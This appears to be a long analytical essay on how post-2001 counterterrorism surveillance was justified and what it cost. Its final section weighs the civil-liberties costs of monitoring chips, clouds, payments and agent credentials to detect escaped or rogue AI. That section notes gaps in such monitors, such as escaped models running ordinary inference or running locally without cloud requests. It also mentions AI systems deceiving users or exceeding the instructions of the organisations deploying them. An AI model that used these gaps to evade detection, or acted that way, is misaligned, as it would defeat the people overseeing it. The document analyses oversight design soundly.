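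Human Rights Watch's *Illusion of Justice* (2014), written with Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, reports that nearly half of the more than 500 federal terrorism convictions since September 2001 came from informant-based cases. The share involving stings is less clear, because Salon's *How the FBI is creating terrorists* (2014) quotes the report as saying that the informant played an active role in the plot in almost 30% "of those cases", which could mean about 30% of all convictions or about 15%. The journalist Trevor Aaronson's 2011 count in *Mother Jones*, which attributed 158 of 508 prosecutions to stings, supports the higher figure. Aaronson judged that an informant had led the plot in 49 of those 158.

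The case of James Cromitie is probably the hardest for the FBI to defend. Cromitie, a poor man from Newburgh, New York, met an informant who offered him as much as $250,000 to take part in an attack. He and three other men planted fake bombs outside two synagogues in the Bronx in May 2009, and he planned to shoot down military planes. All four received 25 years in prison. The trial judge, Colleen McMahon, wrote that Cromitie had been incapable of committing an act of terrorism on his own. She later ordered the release of all four, ending with Cromitie in January 2024.

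Yet a jury had rejected Cromitie's claim of entrapment, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. American law allows a sting if the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime, and by 2014 no defendant in a federal terrorism case since the 2001 attacks had won with an entrapment defence. That record could mean either that the FBI chose the right people or that the legal test is too easy for the government to pass.

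Human Rights Watch chose the 27 cases it examined closely to illustrate problems, so they cannot show how common such problems are. It also accepts that many prosecutions properly targeted people who were planning or financing attacks. The share of cases with informants is, on its own, weak evidence that agencies have a stake in the threat, because investigators also use informants against drug gangs and corrupt politicians. One would need to know how many of the people caught in stings would otherwise have met a real accomplice, and nobody can observe that.

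### The growth of the Department of Homeland Security

President Bush at first resisted creating a new department and ran homeland security from a small White House office. He changed his position in June 2002, when Congress was already working on its own bill. The Homeland Security Act passed that November, and in March 2003 the Department of Homeland Security took over 22 agencies, including the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the agencies that handled customs and immigration, with about 180,000 employees in total.

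George W. Bush asked Congress for $36.2 billion for the Department of Homeland Security for 2004, its first full budget year. Joe Biden asked for $107.9 billion for 2025, roughly 75% more after inflation. In July 2025 Congress added about $165 billion, to be spent over several years. The department now has more than 260,000 employees, and a bill before Congress would also give it a power over AI.

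This is weaker support for Niskanen than it looks, because hurricanes and elections explain much of the growth. Most of the 2025 addition was for border security and immigration enforcement, on which Trump had campaigned, and more than $20 billion of Biden's request was for disaster relief. The department did not need to exaggerate terrorism to get this money, although Congress had created it in response to terrorism, which put it in a good position to receive the money.

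The nine specialists Laperruque surveyed were split on whether the department still serves the mission Congress founded it for. Spencer Ackerman thought the question was poorly worded. If the mission was "treating immigration like terrorism", he wrote, the department was doing an accelerated version of its original job. The department therefore still depends just as much on there being some threat to the homeland, though less on terrorism in particular.

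### Caution, public demand and unseen successes

Officials may ask for wide powers simply because they are worried. The FBI investigated Omar Mateen for ten months, partly with informants, and closed the case in 2014 for lack of evidence. Two years later he carried out the Orlando nightclub shooting. An agent who remembers that case has a reason to keep the next file open that has nothing to do with budgets.

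Leaders of agencies with a stake in the threat have also resisted raising the alarm. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, said after leaving office that his department had often been the least inclined in the administration to raise the national threat level. He also described arguing against colleagues who wanted to raise it just before the 2004 election, though a secretary trying to maximise his budget would presumably have agreed with them.

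Public demand also plays a large part. In July 2013, weeks after the Snowden leaks, 47% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that their bigger concern was anti-terrorism policy going too far in restricting civil liberties, while 35% were more concerned that it did not go far enough to protect the country. In December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 56% thought policy did not go far enough and 28% thought it went too far. Politicians who respond to such swings are doing roughly what voters ask. *The Moral Hazard of Terrorism Prevention* (Dragu 2017) studies the long-run effects of this pattern, in which democracies restrict speech and other rights after each major attack. The moral hazard in the title is that an agency that gains powers after an attack has slightly less to lose from one.

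Fear explains why powers expand better than why they stay. Laperruque reports that almost all of his respondents thought the public had become more sceptical of granting such powers than it was in 2001, while the presidency had kept them. (This was their impression, and they took no poll.)

Defenders also say that the public never hears about many of the plots that agencies stop. This must be partly true, since revealing how an agency found a plot can ruin the method. But outside reviewers can still examine the classified cases. The oversight board did so, and found Section 702 much more useful than the phone records. It would not have reached such different conclusions if it had been unable to judge the programs' value or had simply believed the agencies.

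### Telling a stake from justified vigilance

Caution and self-interest can both lead an agency to act on weak evidence, so a long list of needless investigations does not show which one motivated it. However, cautious and self-interested officials should differ in the probabilities they report. A cautious official can judge a plot 2% likely and still want to investigate, because a missed attack would be terrible. An official whose budget depends on the threat has a reason to overstate the probability of the same plot, perhaps as 20%.

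If agencies had to record numerical forecasts and later reveal them to an outside body, that body could test whether they exaggerate threats. Forecasts of attacks would be hard to score, since a successful agency prevents the attacks it predicts. Forecasts of events outside the agency's control would work better, such as whether a foreign group will acquire a certain weapon within two years. If an agency's forecasts consistently overstated the danger, that would suggest it has a stake in the threat, or at least a culture that needs correcting.

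It is also informative to watch what an agency does with a programme that has failed. An agency concerned only with security should drop it and spend the money on something better. Several have done so:

- The NSA stopped collecting records of Americans' emails in bulk in 2011, before the public knew about the programme. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall had been pressing it for evidence that the records were useful.
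- The Department of Homeland Security suspended a scheme in 2011 that had required tens of thousands of men and boys, mostly from Muslim-majority countries, to register with the immigration authorities. It decided that newer systems had made the scheme redundant.
- The department also abandoned its colour-coded threat levels in 2011. In nine years the national level had never fallen to either of the two lowest colours.
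- The TSA stopped making most passengers take off their shoes in July 2025, almost 19 years after it had made the rule universal.

These cases show that agencies do sometimes give things up, but mostly activities that used staff time or damaged public goodwill. They were less willing to part with the underlying authority. The rules for the registration scheme stayed on the books until December 2016, more than five years after officials had stopped using them. The NSA gave up its last phone-records programme while the administration tried to keep the power behind it. An unused power is almost no burden to an agency, so the agency has little reason to seek its repeal even when it has no further use for the programme.

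## What the powers cost and what security they bought

A civil-liberties cost is a loss of lawful freedom, or of protection against the state, that people suffer because a power exists or because officials use it. The loss counts as a cost even if the power is legal and worth having. People outside the agency that keeps the power bear most of these costs.

| Cost | What people lose | How to measure it |
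|---|---|---|
| Chilled lawful conduct | They give up reading, speech or contacts because someone may be watching | Compare behaviour before and after people learn of surveillance, or remind a random group of it |
| Wrongful suspicion | Officials search, question or list them although they are harmless | Check a sample of the people under suspicion and count the errors |
| Unequal burden | Their group bears more suspicion than its conduct explains | Compare how often searches of different groups find anything |
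| Lost control over government | Voters, legislators and judges cannot check what officials do | Count the years a programme ran before outsiders could contest it, and the lawsuits that ended without a ruling |

Much of the evidence on chilling effects and security gains is weaker than campaigners or officials suggest. To measure either, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the powers, such as how many more articles people would have read or how many more attacks attackers would have carried out.

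### Chilled searches and reading

Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 gave researchers something close to an experiment. Millions of people learned within days how much the NSA could see, although the surveillance had not changed.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google's published search trends in eleven countries for 282 terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity. In the United States, searches for terms that might interest the government fell by about 5% while searching in general kept growing. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described the change as small but definite, and called a report that Americans had "stopped searching" for forbidden words a wild exaggeration. A 2017 version of the study covered 41 countries and again found a significant fall.

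Google's figures are a scaled index, so nobody can convert them into a number of lost searches. Some people may also have switched search engines. Rosso and colleagues (2020) found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, jumped in June 2013. People who switched gave up some convenience but could still find what they wanted.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied Wikipedia, which publishes actual page views. Penney matched 48 articles to a Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "jihad", and added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The statistical model was an interrupted time series:

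views = b₀ + b₁ × (month) + b₂ × (1 from June 2013, otherwise 0) + b₃ × (months since the disclosures)

b₂ measures a sudden jump or drop, and b₃ measures a change in the trend. Wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in two of the months, so Penney also ran the model without that article. Views of the other 47 articles dropped by just under 25% at the break, and their trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000. Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its traffic that June, which leaves roughly ten percentage points of the drop to attribute to surveillance. Articles about security agencies, infrastructure and popular subjects showed no significant drop.

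The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* puts the effect at 20%. That is close to the raw difference between the monthly averages before and after the disclosures, which does not account for Wikipedia's general decline.

### The courtroom dispute over the Wikipedia study

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's research in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the Justice Department hired a statistician to examine it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, made several damaging points:

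- Of the 48 articles, 35 had reached their peak before May 2013, and only two peaked in that month.
- The model also finds a significant reversal if one tells it to look in April or May instead of June.
- The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had sent readers to articles such as "Jihad" and "Ammonium nitrate", so some decline was due anyway.
- Fewer people read these articles in summer, and summer months made up six of the 15 months after the disclosures but only three of the 17 before.
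- Between 2015 and 2018, average views were often back at about the level of the peak months before June 2013.

Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that views of single articles are too noisy to judge by their peaks. Salzberg had illustrated the argument with articles on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which few people would be nervous about reading. Views of the four articles that survey respondents had rated most sensitive, including those on car bombs and improvised explosive devices, all rose until June 2013 and then dropped abruptly. These articles are the right place to look for a chilling effect, but people would also look them up after a bombing. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Salzberg Declaration*, replied that deleting awkward data could not make up for causes the model had left out.

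Some immediate chill seems likely, because the Google searches moved the same way. The case for a lasting chill is much weaker. Sören Preibusch, whose work Penney describes, studied Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor and found that people's new caution "faded quickly". But the later recovery on Wikipedia does not rule out a lasting effect, since the Paris attacks of November 2015 brought many readers back to the subject.

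In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the opening of a book on chilling effects, Penney writes that the surveillance affected tens of millions of people. The Wikipedia data cannot directly support that number. Even if surveillance explains the whole gap between actual page views and the earlier rising trend, the model implies about 18.5 million missing views over 15 months, and one person can account for many of them.

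### Newer experiments and the Stasi

In a 2026 experiment reported in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt contained a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic, which were randomly assigned to mention the collection of people's data or not. This randomization avoids the problem of other events happening at the same time. When the prompts mentioned data collection, participants' comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable fell by 13% for searching for information and by 23% for disclosing something personal.

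These effects are small, and the experiment covered tracking by companies as well as by governments. It mostly measured comfort, although people who said they were willing to search had to paste in a link to what they found. Participants who happened to receive more reminders were less comfortable searching, but not clearly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information. Other experiments have found no significant effect. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024), for example, taught Austrian students about data collection and saw no significant change in their behaviour.

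Penney now stresses a slower harm, worrying that surveillance is shaping "the baseline of how we live", according to Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026). Neither a six-week experiment nor a study of one month's disclosures could detect such a gradual change.

The best evidence on slow effects comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 unofficial informers in 1989, more than one for every hundred people. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) examines whether places with more informers fared worse after reunification. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the paper compares places on either side of administrative borders. It also uses an instrumental variable to isolate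 differences in informer numbers that came from how the Stasi organised itself.

People in areas the Stasi had spied on more heavily still trusted each other and institutions less years after it was gone. In an earlier version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2015) also found that these areas had less self-employment, fewer patents, higher unemployment and larger population losses through the 1990s and 2000s.

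These results don't apply directly to the NSA, because the Stasi served a dictatorship and its informers were often colleagues or friends of the people they reported on. The results are more relevant to informants in mosques than to a database of phone calls. Also, from 1992 Germans could read their Stasi files and find out who had betrayed them, which may have damaged trust as much as the spying did.

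### A base-rate example

The number of harmless people a screening programme puts under suspicion depends heavily on how rare dangerous people are. Suppose the government screens 300 million people, of whom 3,000 are dangerous, with a test that is right 99% of the time for dangerous and harmless people alike.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,970 | 2,999,970 | 3,002,940 |
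| Not flagged | 30 | 296,997,030 | 296,997,060 |
| Everyone | 3,000 | 299,997,000 | 300,000,000 |

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. If b is the share of people who are dangerous, s the share of dangerous people the test flags, and f the share of harmless people it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). For half the flags to be correct here, the test could flag no more than about one harmless person in 100,000.

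Even the 99% figure is optimistic. In a 2006 paper for the Cato Institute, Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper argued that data mining works for credit-card fraud because banks see thousands of frauds a year and can learn what they look like. Terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another to reveal a pattern like this.

The test is more useful if it only ranks leads for further checks. A flag raises the chance that someone is dangerous from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000, which might justify a quick look at records the agency already holds. A second, independent test of equal accuracy would leave 2,940 dangerous people and about 30,000 harmless ones, so roughly one in eleven of the remaining flags would be correct. A third such test would raise that share to about nine in ten.

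Real checks are rarely independent. Someone who visits family in Pakistan, phones them and sends them money may look suspicious in three databases for one innocent reason. The first round would also take about 1,500 people a full year, at an hour per person checked. Ranking leads protects harmless people only if a flag has no other consequences. If an airline refuses to let flagged people board, or the flag stays on file for other agencies to find, a thousand harmless people suffer for each correct flag.

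The same test gives investigators much more reliable results when they start with a smaller group, such as a known plotter's contacts. If one in a hundred of those contacts is dangerous, half of the test's flags are correct. Each step further from the plotter, such as to contacts of contacts, brings in more harmless people and makes the flags less reliable.

Audits can measure some of the errors in the terrorism watchlist. In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had kept nearly 24,000 people on the list because of outdated or irrelevant information. Nobody outside the government can run such an audit, because the list is secret.

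### Unequal burdens and lost control

After 2001 the New York Police Department sent officers to map the cafés, shops and mosques that Muslims used. Thomas Galati, who commanded the department's intelligence division, testified in 2012 that in more than six years this work had not produced a lead that started a terrorism investigation. The mapping reduced people's privacy because of their religion and ancestry, with very little benefit to the public.

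Researchers agree less on whether the same surveillance chills some groups more than others. In *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (Slate, 2017), Penney reported that it does, and that women and younger internet users were less likely to take steps to defend themselves. Festic and colleagues found that women, older people and the less educated felt less comfortable online in general, but found no consistent evidence that reminders of surveillance affected them more.

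Wikimedia's lawsuit illustrates the loss of control over government. The foundation sued in March 2015 over the NSA's tapping of the cables that carry internet traffic. American courts do not accept fear of surveillance as an injury, and in February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a similar challenge because the plaintiffs could only speculate that the NSA was watching them. They could hardly do more, since the government keeps its targets secret. Wikimedia's case failed because the appeals court held that trying it would expose state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in February 2023, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*. After almost eight years, no judge in the case had ruled on whether the surveillance was lawful.

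Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU, one of the specialists Laperruque surveyed, said the biggest unsolved problem of the War on Terror was "deference to the executive branch whenever they mention the words national security."

### Mueller and Stewart's break-even test

In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart evaluated homeland security the way regulators evaluate flood defences. The yearly benefit of a measure is p × L × R, where p is the number of attacks a year that would succeed without it, L is the loss from each attack and R is the share of the risk that the measure removes. Because nobody knows p, Mueller and Stewart calculated how large it would have to be for the benefit to equal the cost, C:

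p = C / (L × R)

By 2009 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than it had in 2001. One analysis assumed that the extra spending removed 45% of the risk, on top of the 50% that older measures already removed. A car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in May 2010 might have caused a loss of $100 million. On these assumptions, the extra spending would have been worthwhile only if it protected the country against 1,667 such attacks a year, more than four a day.

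The answer depends heavily on L, the cost of an attack. The formula gives 33 attacks a year if each would cost $5 billion, and slightly less than one a year at $200 billion, roughly the scale of September 2001. If a nuclear explosion in a city would cost $5 trillion, preventing one every thirty years would be enough to justify the spending. Defenders of the spending therefore need to argue that catastrophic attacks are fairly likely and that the new measures stop them, but few airport checkpoints or fusion centres have much to do with preventing a nuclear attack.

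The spending total also combines measures that differ widely in cost-effectiveness. In a 2008 article, Stewart and Mueller estimated that hardened cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life they saved, while air marshals cost about $180 million. The doors pass almost any test regulators use, and they do not require anyone to watch the passengers. The $75 billion excludes the harm from lost privacy and wrongful suspicion. Counting that harm would raise the number of attacks the spending must prevent to be justified.

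### Attacks that did not happen

The absence of another attack on the scale of September 2001 in the United States is weak evidence that the new powers worked, though officials often credit them. If such an attack would have happened about once every fifty years without the new measures, the chance of 25 years without one would still have been 60%. If it would have happened every five years, the chance would have been less than half of one per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a frequent threat that the new measures did nothing to stop, but it is consistent with either a rare threat or a frequent one that good security contained.

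Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said in October 2024 that MI5 and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage plots since March 2017. Even if only a few would have succeeded, stopping them was a serious benefit, but the total does not show which powers were necessary.

In August 2006, a British operation stopped a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, which could have killed well over a thousand people. Investigators had hidden a camera and a microphone in the flat where the men were preparing the bombs, and had intercepted emails to Pakistan. The operation is one of the most impressive known successes of surveillance. It is an excellent argument for surveillance of suspects, but it does not justify collecting everyone's records.

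The strongest support for bulk collection comes from the *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) by David Anderson, a former independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws. Anderson and a security-cleared team examined about sixty cases and concluded that bulk collection of communications records, a power similar to the NSA's phone-records programme, had a proven use, and that the alternatives were often slower, riskier or more intrusive.

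American reviewers had found almost no value in the NSA's phone records. Anderson may have reached a different conclusion partly because he used a broader standard. The American board looked for cases in which the records had changed the outcome, whereas he also counted saving time or avoiding a more intrusive method as a benefit. He was asked to judge whether the powers were useful, not whether they were proportionate, and the agencies supplied the case studies. Still, his findings are good evidence that bulk data sometimes helps.

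### Waldron on the image of balance

Politicians usually describe these powers as a balance between liberty and security. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised that image in the essay *Security and Liberty* (2003). His most important objection is that most people may keep their liberty and gain security because a minority loses its liberty, whereas "balance" suggests that each person gives up some liberty in return for security. A voter who supports detaining foreign suspects without trial, for instance, runs hardly any risk of detention and so gives up almost no liberty for any security gained.

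Waldron raised three other objections:

- Some rights exist to protect individuals from calculations about the general good, so a new danger is not automatically a reason to reduce them.
- Giving the state more power against terrorists also gives it more power to harm people itself, and that danger belongs in any calculation about security.
- Frightened people may want the government to do something harsh whether or not it works, so supporters of a new power should have to show that it would actually make people safer.

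Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who also dispute the ratchet argument, reply that trade-offs are unavoidable. They argue that a government already using the best available policies can gain security only by giving up some liberty, and that refusing to weigh the two means choosing badly. The argument holds under that condition, but governments often do not meet it. For example, ending the NSA's phone-records programme restored some privacy with little or no visible loss of security.

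They also argue that majorities pass laws that burden minorities in normal times too, and that there is no good reason to think emergencies make this worse. One could add that a burden may fall on one group because the threat comes from within it, and that members of the minority also die in terrorist attacks. An unequal burden is therefore not always unjust, but the majority may still fail to weigh it properly, because people who gain security without bearing the burden have little reason to ask whether a milder measure would work as well.

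A state may sometimes place heavy burdens on a few people for everyone's benefit, as it does when it quarantines travellers with a dangerous infection. It can tell those travellers why it is holding them, test them, release them on a known date and pay them for lost work. People on a secret watchlist get no explanation, no test that could clear them, no end date and no compensation.

It matters a great deal which 3 million harmless people the test in the base-rate example flags. If they were a random 1% of the population, every voter would face the same small risk of false suspicion and could decide whether the extra security was worth it. If the flags depend on religion, family origin or travel, most voters can approve the programme while facing little of that risk.

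## Monitoring chips, data centres and networks for rogue AI

As with a search for terrorists, the harm that a search for rogue AI would do to civil liberties depends largely on how many harmless people it covers. A running AI system needs chips, electricity, a network connection and usually someone's money, and each of these leaves records. A permanent detection programme would collect these records and check them for AI systems that nobody has authorised. No government is known to run such a programme. Parts of it exist, but companies and governments mostly built them for other purposes, such as billing customers, catching fraud or keeping advanced chips out of China.

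*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The first six rows below draw on these ratings.

| Layer | Who would hold the data | What it reveals | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | A regulator, using makers' and sellers' records | Who owns how much AI hardware | Proposed; customs data already allow partial tracking |
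| Location check | Chip maker, exporter or regulator | The country or region a chip is in | Feasible soon; a US bill is pending |
| Know-your-customer rule | Cloud provider | A customer's identity, owners and stated purpose | Providers run some checks; a 2023 US order for a wider duty is gone |
| Billing and power records | Cloud provider, electricity company | How much computing a customer does, and when | Exists |
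| Workload classification | Cloud provider | The kind of job, such as training a model | Works in cooperative tests |
| Meters inside chips | Chip owner and regulator | The number of calculations performed | Needs years of research |
| Credentials for AI agents | Employers and software firms, perhaps a public registry | Which agent acted, and for whom | Credentials exist; the registry is a proposal |
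| Internet traffic and payments | Internet and cloud companies, banks | Which AI services someone uses, and when | Records exist; nobody combines them for this purpose |

### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would give every advanced AI chip an identifier and record its owner from manufacture to disposal. This is practical because few factories can make such chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A register of those chips would reveal some trade secrets but very little about private life. If it also covered gaming computers and laptops, it would list the households that own them.

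A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. O'Gara and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over an encrypted connection.
2. The chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip has.
3. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the answer took.
4. The delay gives an estimate of the chip's distance, and several servers together narrow down the region.

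A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of it, so it cannot be in China. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The timing check does not reveal what the chip is computing. A data-centre chip's location is a business detail, but repeated checks on a laptop would produce a rough record of its owner's travels.

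Congress is close to requiring something like this for exported chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. In July 2026 Beijing protested against a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December the defence bill had not become law.

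The Act might not lead to electronic tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips abroad. Periodic audits of a customer's premises would meet that requirement. The industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips and a member of that association, privately said it could meet them, according to Representative Bill Foster in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. On 30 November it announced that companies abroad that rent out its chips must install software that can track the chips for US government audits,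 so some tracking will probably begin whatever Congress does.

The Act covers chips outside the United States and is meant to detect their diversion to countries such as China, not to find rogue AI. It would still create much of the system that a search for rogue AI would need, and a later Congress could extend it to chips inside the country.

### Cloud customers and what they run

A know-your-customer rule requires cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, to verify their customers' identities, as banks do when someone opens an account. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to write such a rule for foreigners who rent enough computing to train a very large model. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, during training. Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*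 (2024) that renting that much computing would cost at least $100 million, far more than most individuals could afford. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Customer checks may return through the AI Overwatch Act, one of the measures attached to the defence bill. According to Faisal, the act is also meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. Cloud companies could hardly comply without identifying their customers. The checks that providers already run are also useful against rogue AI, because in early 2026 AI models could not reliably get past them.

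How much such a rule reveals depends on what the provider must collect and who can see it. In one version Ansari describes, the provider only adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning as the total nears a threshold, without opening the customer's data or code. A version that gave officials the whole customer list would be much more intrusive, and in the United States it might be unconstitutional. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. A cloud provider's customer list is a similar record.

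Electricity use can reveal a large computing site even if its owner declares nothing. Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average. Infrared cameras can also detect the waste heat of an undeclared data centre. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

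The law treats the same technique differently when officials point it at a house. In 1992 federal agents aimed a thermal camera at a home in Oregon to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2001 that this was a search and presumptively needed a warrant. A home computer running an AI model day and night also gives off heat, but so do many ordinary appliances.

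Cloud providers could also use software to classify their customers' jobs from signs such as power use and data traffic, without reading the data. In tests on cooperative systems, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time about both training and other jobs, and that one in a thousand of the jobs customers declare as something else is really training. Only about one in 54 of the jobs it flagged would then be training. That error rate might be acceptable if the provider followed up by asking the customer about the job, but not if it suspended the account.

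A more basic limitation is that these classifiers are designed to detect training, and an escaped model has already been trained. It would be doing inference, which means running a finished model, and so would a huge number of legitimate copies. Telling them apart could require reading their prompts and answers. Many AI companies already monitor these exchanges for attempts to make biological weapons, among other things. The exchanges also include people's medical questions, private letters and unfinished work, so officials who could search them would learn far more than they could from a power bill.

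Meters built into chips would reveal less, because they would only count calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has counters that engineers could adapt. But Ansari cites an estimate that meters secure enough for regulators would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more to become widespread.

### Agents, internet traffic and payments

Companies have begun to give AI agents their own credentials, much as they give employees passwords and badges. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current systems can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties each AI system to an identified person or company, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

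This approach has an advantage for civil liberties, because a bank or cloud provider could turn away an unregistered agent without anyone searching a private computer. However, a website that admits only registered agents must also decide whether an unregistered visitor is human. If it asks for identification, people can no longer read and write anonymously. The records of an agent that shops, books travel and answers letters for someone would also amount to a fairly complete diary of that person's life.

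The most detailed study of monitoring from outside AI companies is *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, investigations and AI safety. It lists 12 signs that an AI system may be out of control. Among the infrastructure signs, the interviewees most trusted those from what the study calls the inference chokepoint. The most capable models run at a small number of cloud providers, so an agent that relies on one of these models must keep sending requests to its provider, and monitors could watch that traffic. Odd bills and unexplained purchases of computing would be further clues.

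Traffic records of this kind would show which computer contacted an AI provider, when and how often, but not what it sent. They would resemble the phone records the NSA collected in bulk. A monitor looking for odd patterns would have no suspect to start from, so most of the people it flagged would probably be harmless, as in the earlier base-rate example.

American financial institutions already monitor payments, and they sent the Treasury about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023. The law forbids them to tell customers about these reports. Adding signs of rogue AI to the list of things banks look for would be administratively simple, so this is one of the easier ways for monitoring to grow without much debate.

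Bollinger and colleagues also recommend a much less intrusive method, collecting the transcripts people often publish of conversations in which an AI system deceived them or ignored instructions. They rate it highly for feasibility and value, and a British project has used such transcripts to document hundreds of incidents. They also advise monitors to give more weight, for now, to agents that exceed the instructions of the organisation that deployed them. Much of the evidence for those cases is in the organisation's own logs and purchasing records. The study appeared in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face became public, and its methods had not been tested on a confirmed loss of control. They acknowledge that outsiders see less as systems move from the cloud to local machines, and a system that runs entirely on someone's own computer may send no requests to a cloud provider.

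### The strictest treaty proposal

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if built with present methods, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop the development of more capable AI, potentially for decades. The draft is the most detailed description of what strict monitoring would involve, although it is meant to prevent a dangerous system from being built, not to find one that has escaped.

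Its limits on training depend on the number of operations:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must hand over the code, grant supervised access to the data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is banned. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about three times that amount.

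The rules for hardware start at a fairly low level. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Each country has 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and must update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. In the declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they cannot rule out forbidden use, the owner must switch the chips off. (The draft also provides for remote deactivation.)

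The threshold of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An appendix sets out how domestic authorities would find clusters of each size:

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for registration | Methods rated very useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
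| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, stings, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, payments to owners, stings, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

The appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, although the treaty text requires countries to find all of them within 120 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. The methods become more like police work as the clusters get smaller. Satellites can find a huge data centre without anyone entering it, but finding a dozen or two chips in an office requires stings and informers, which carry the risks familiar from terrorism cases.

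The draft would also require governments to monitor people. It restricts research that could make AI more capable or easier to train, and it proposes interviewing researchers and tracking where people who once worked on restricted topics are now employed. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They would bear a heavy burden because of what they know, whether or not they had broken any rule.

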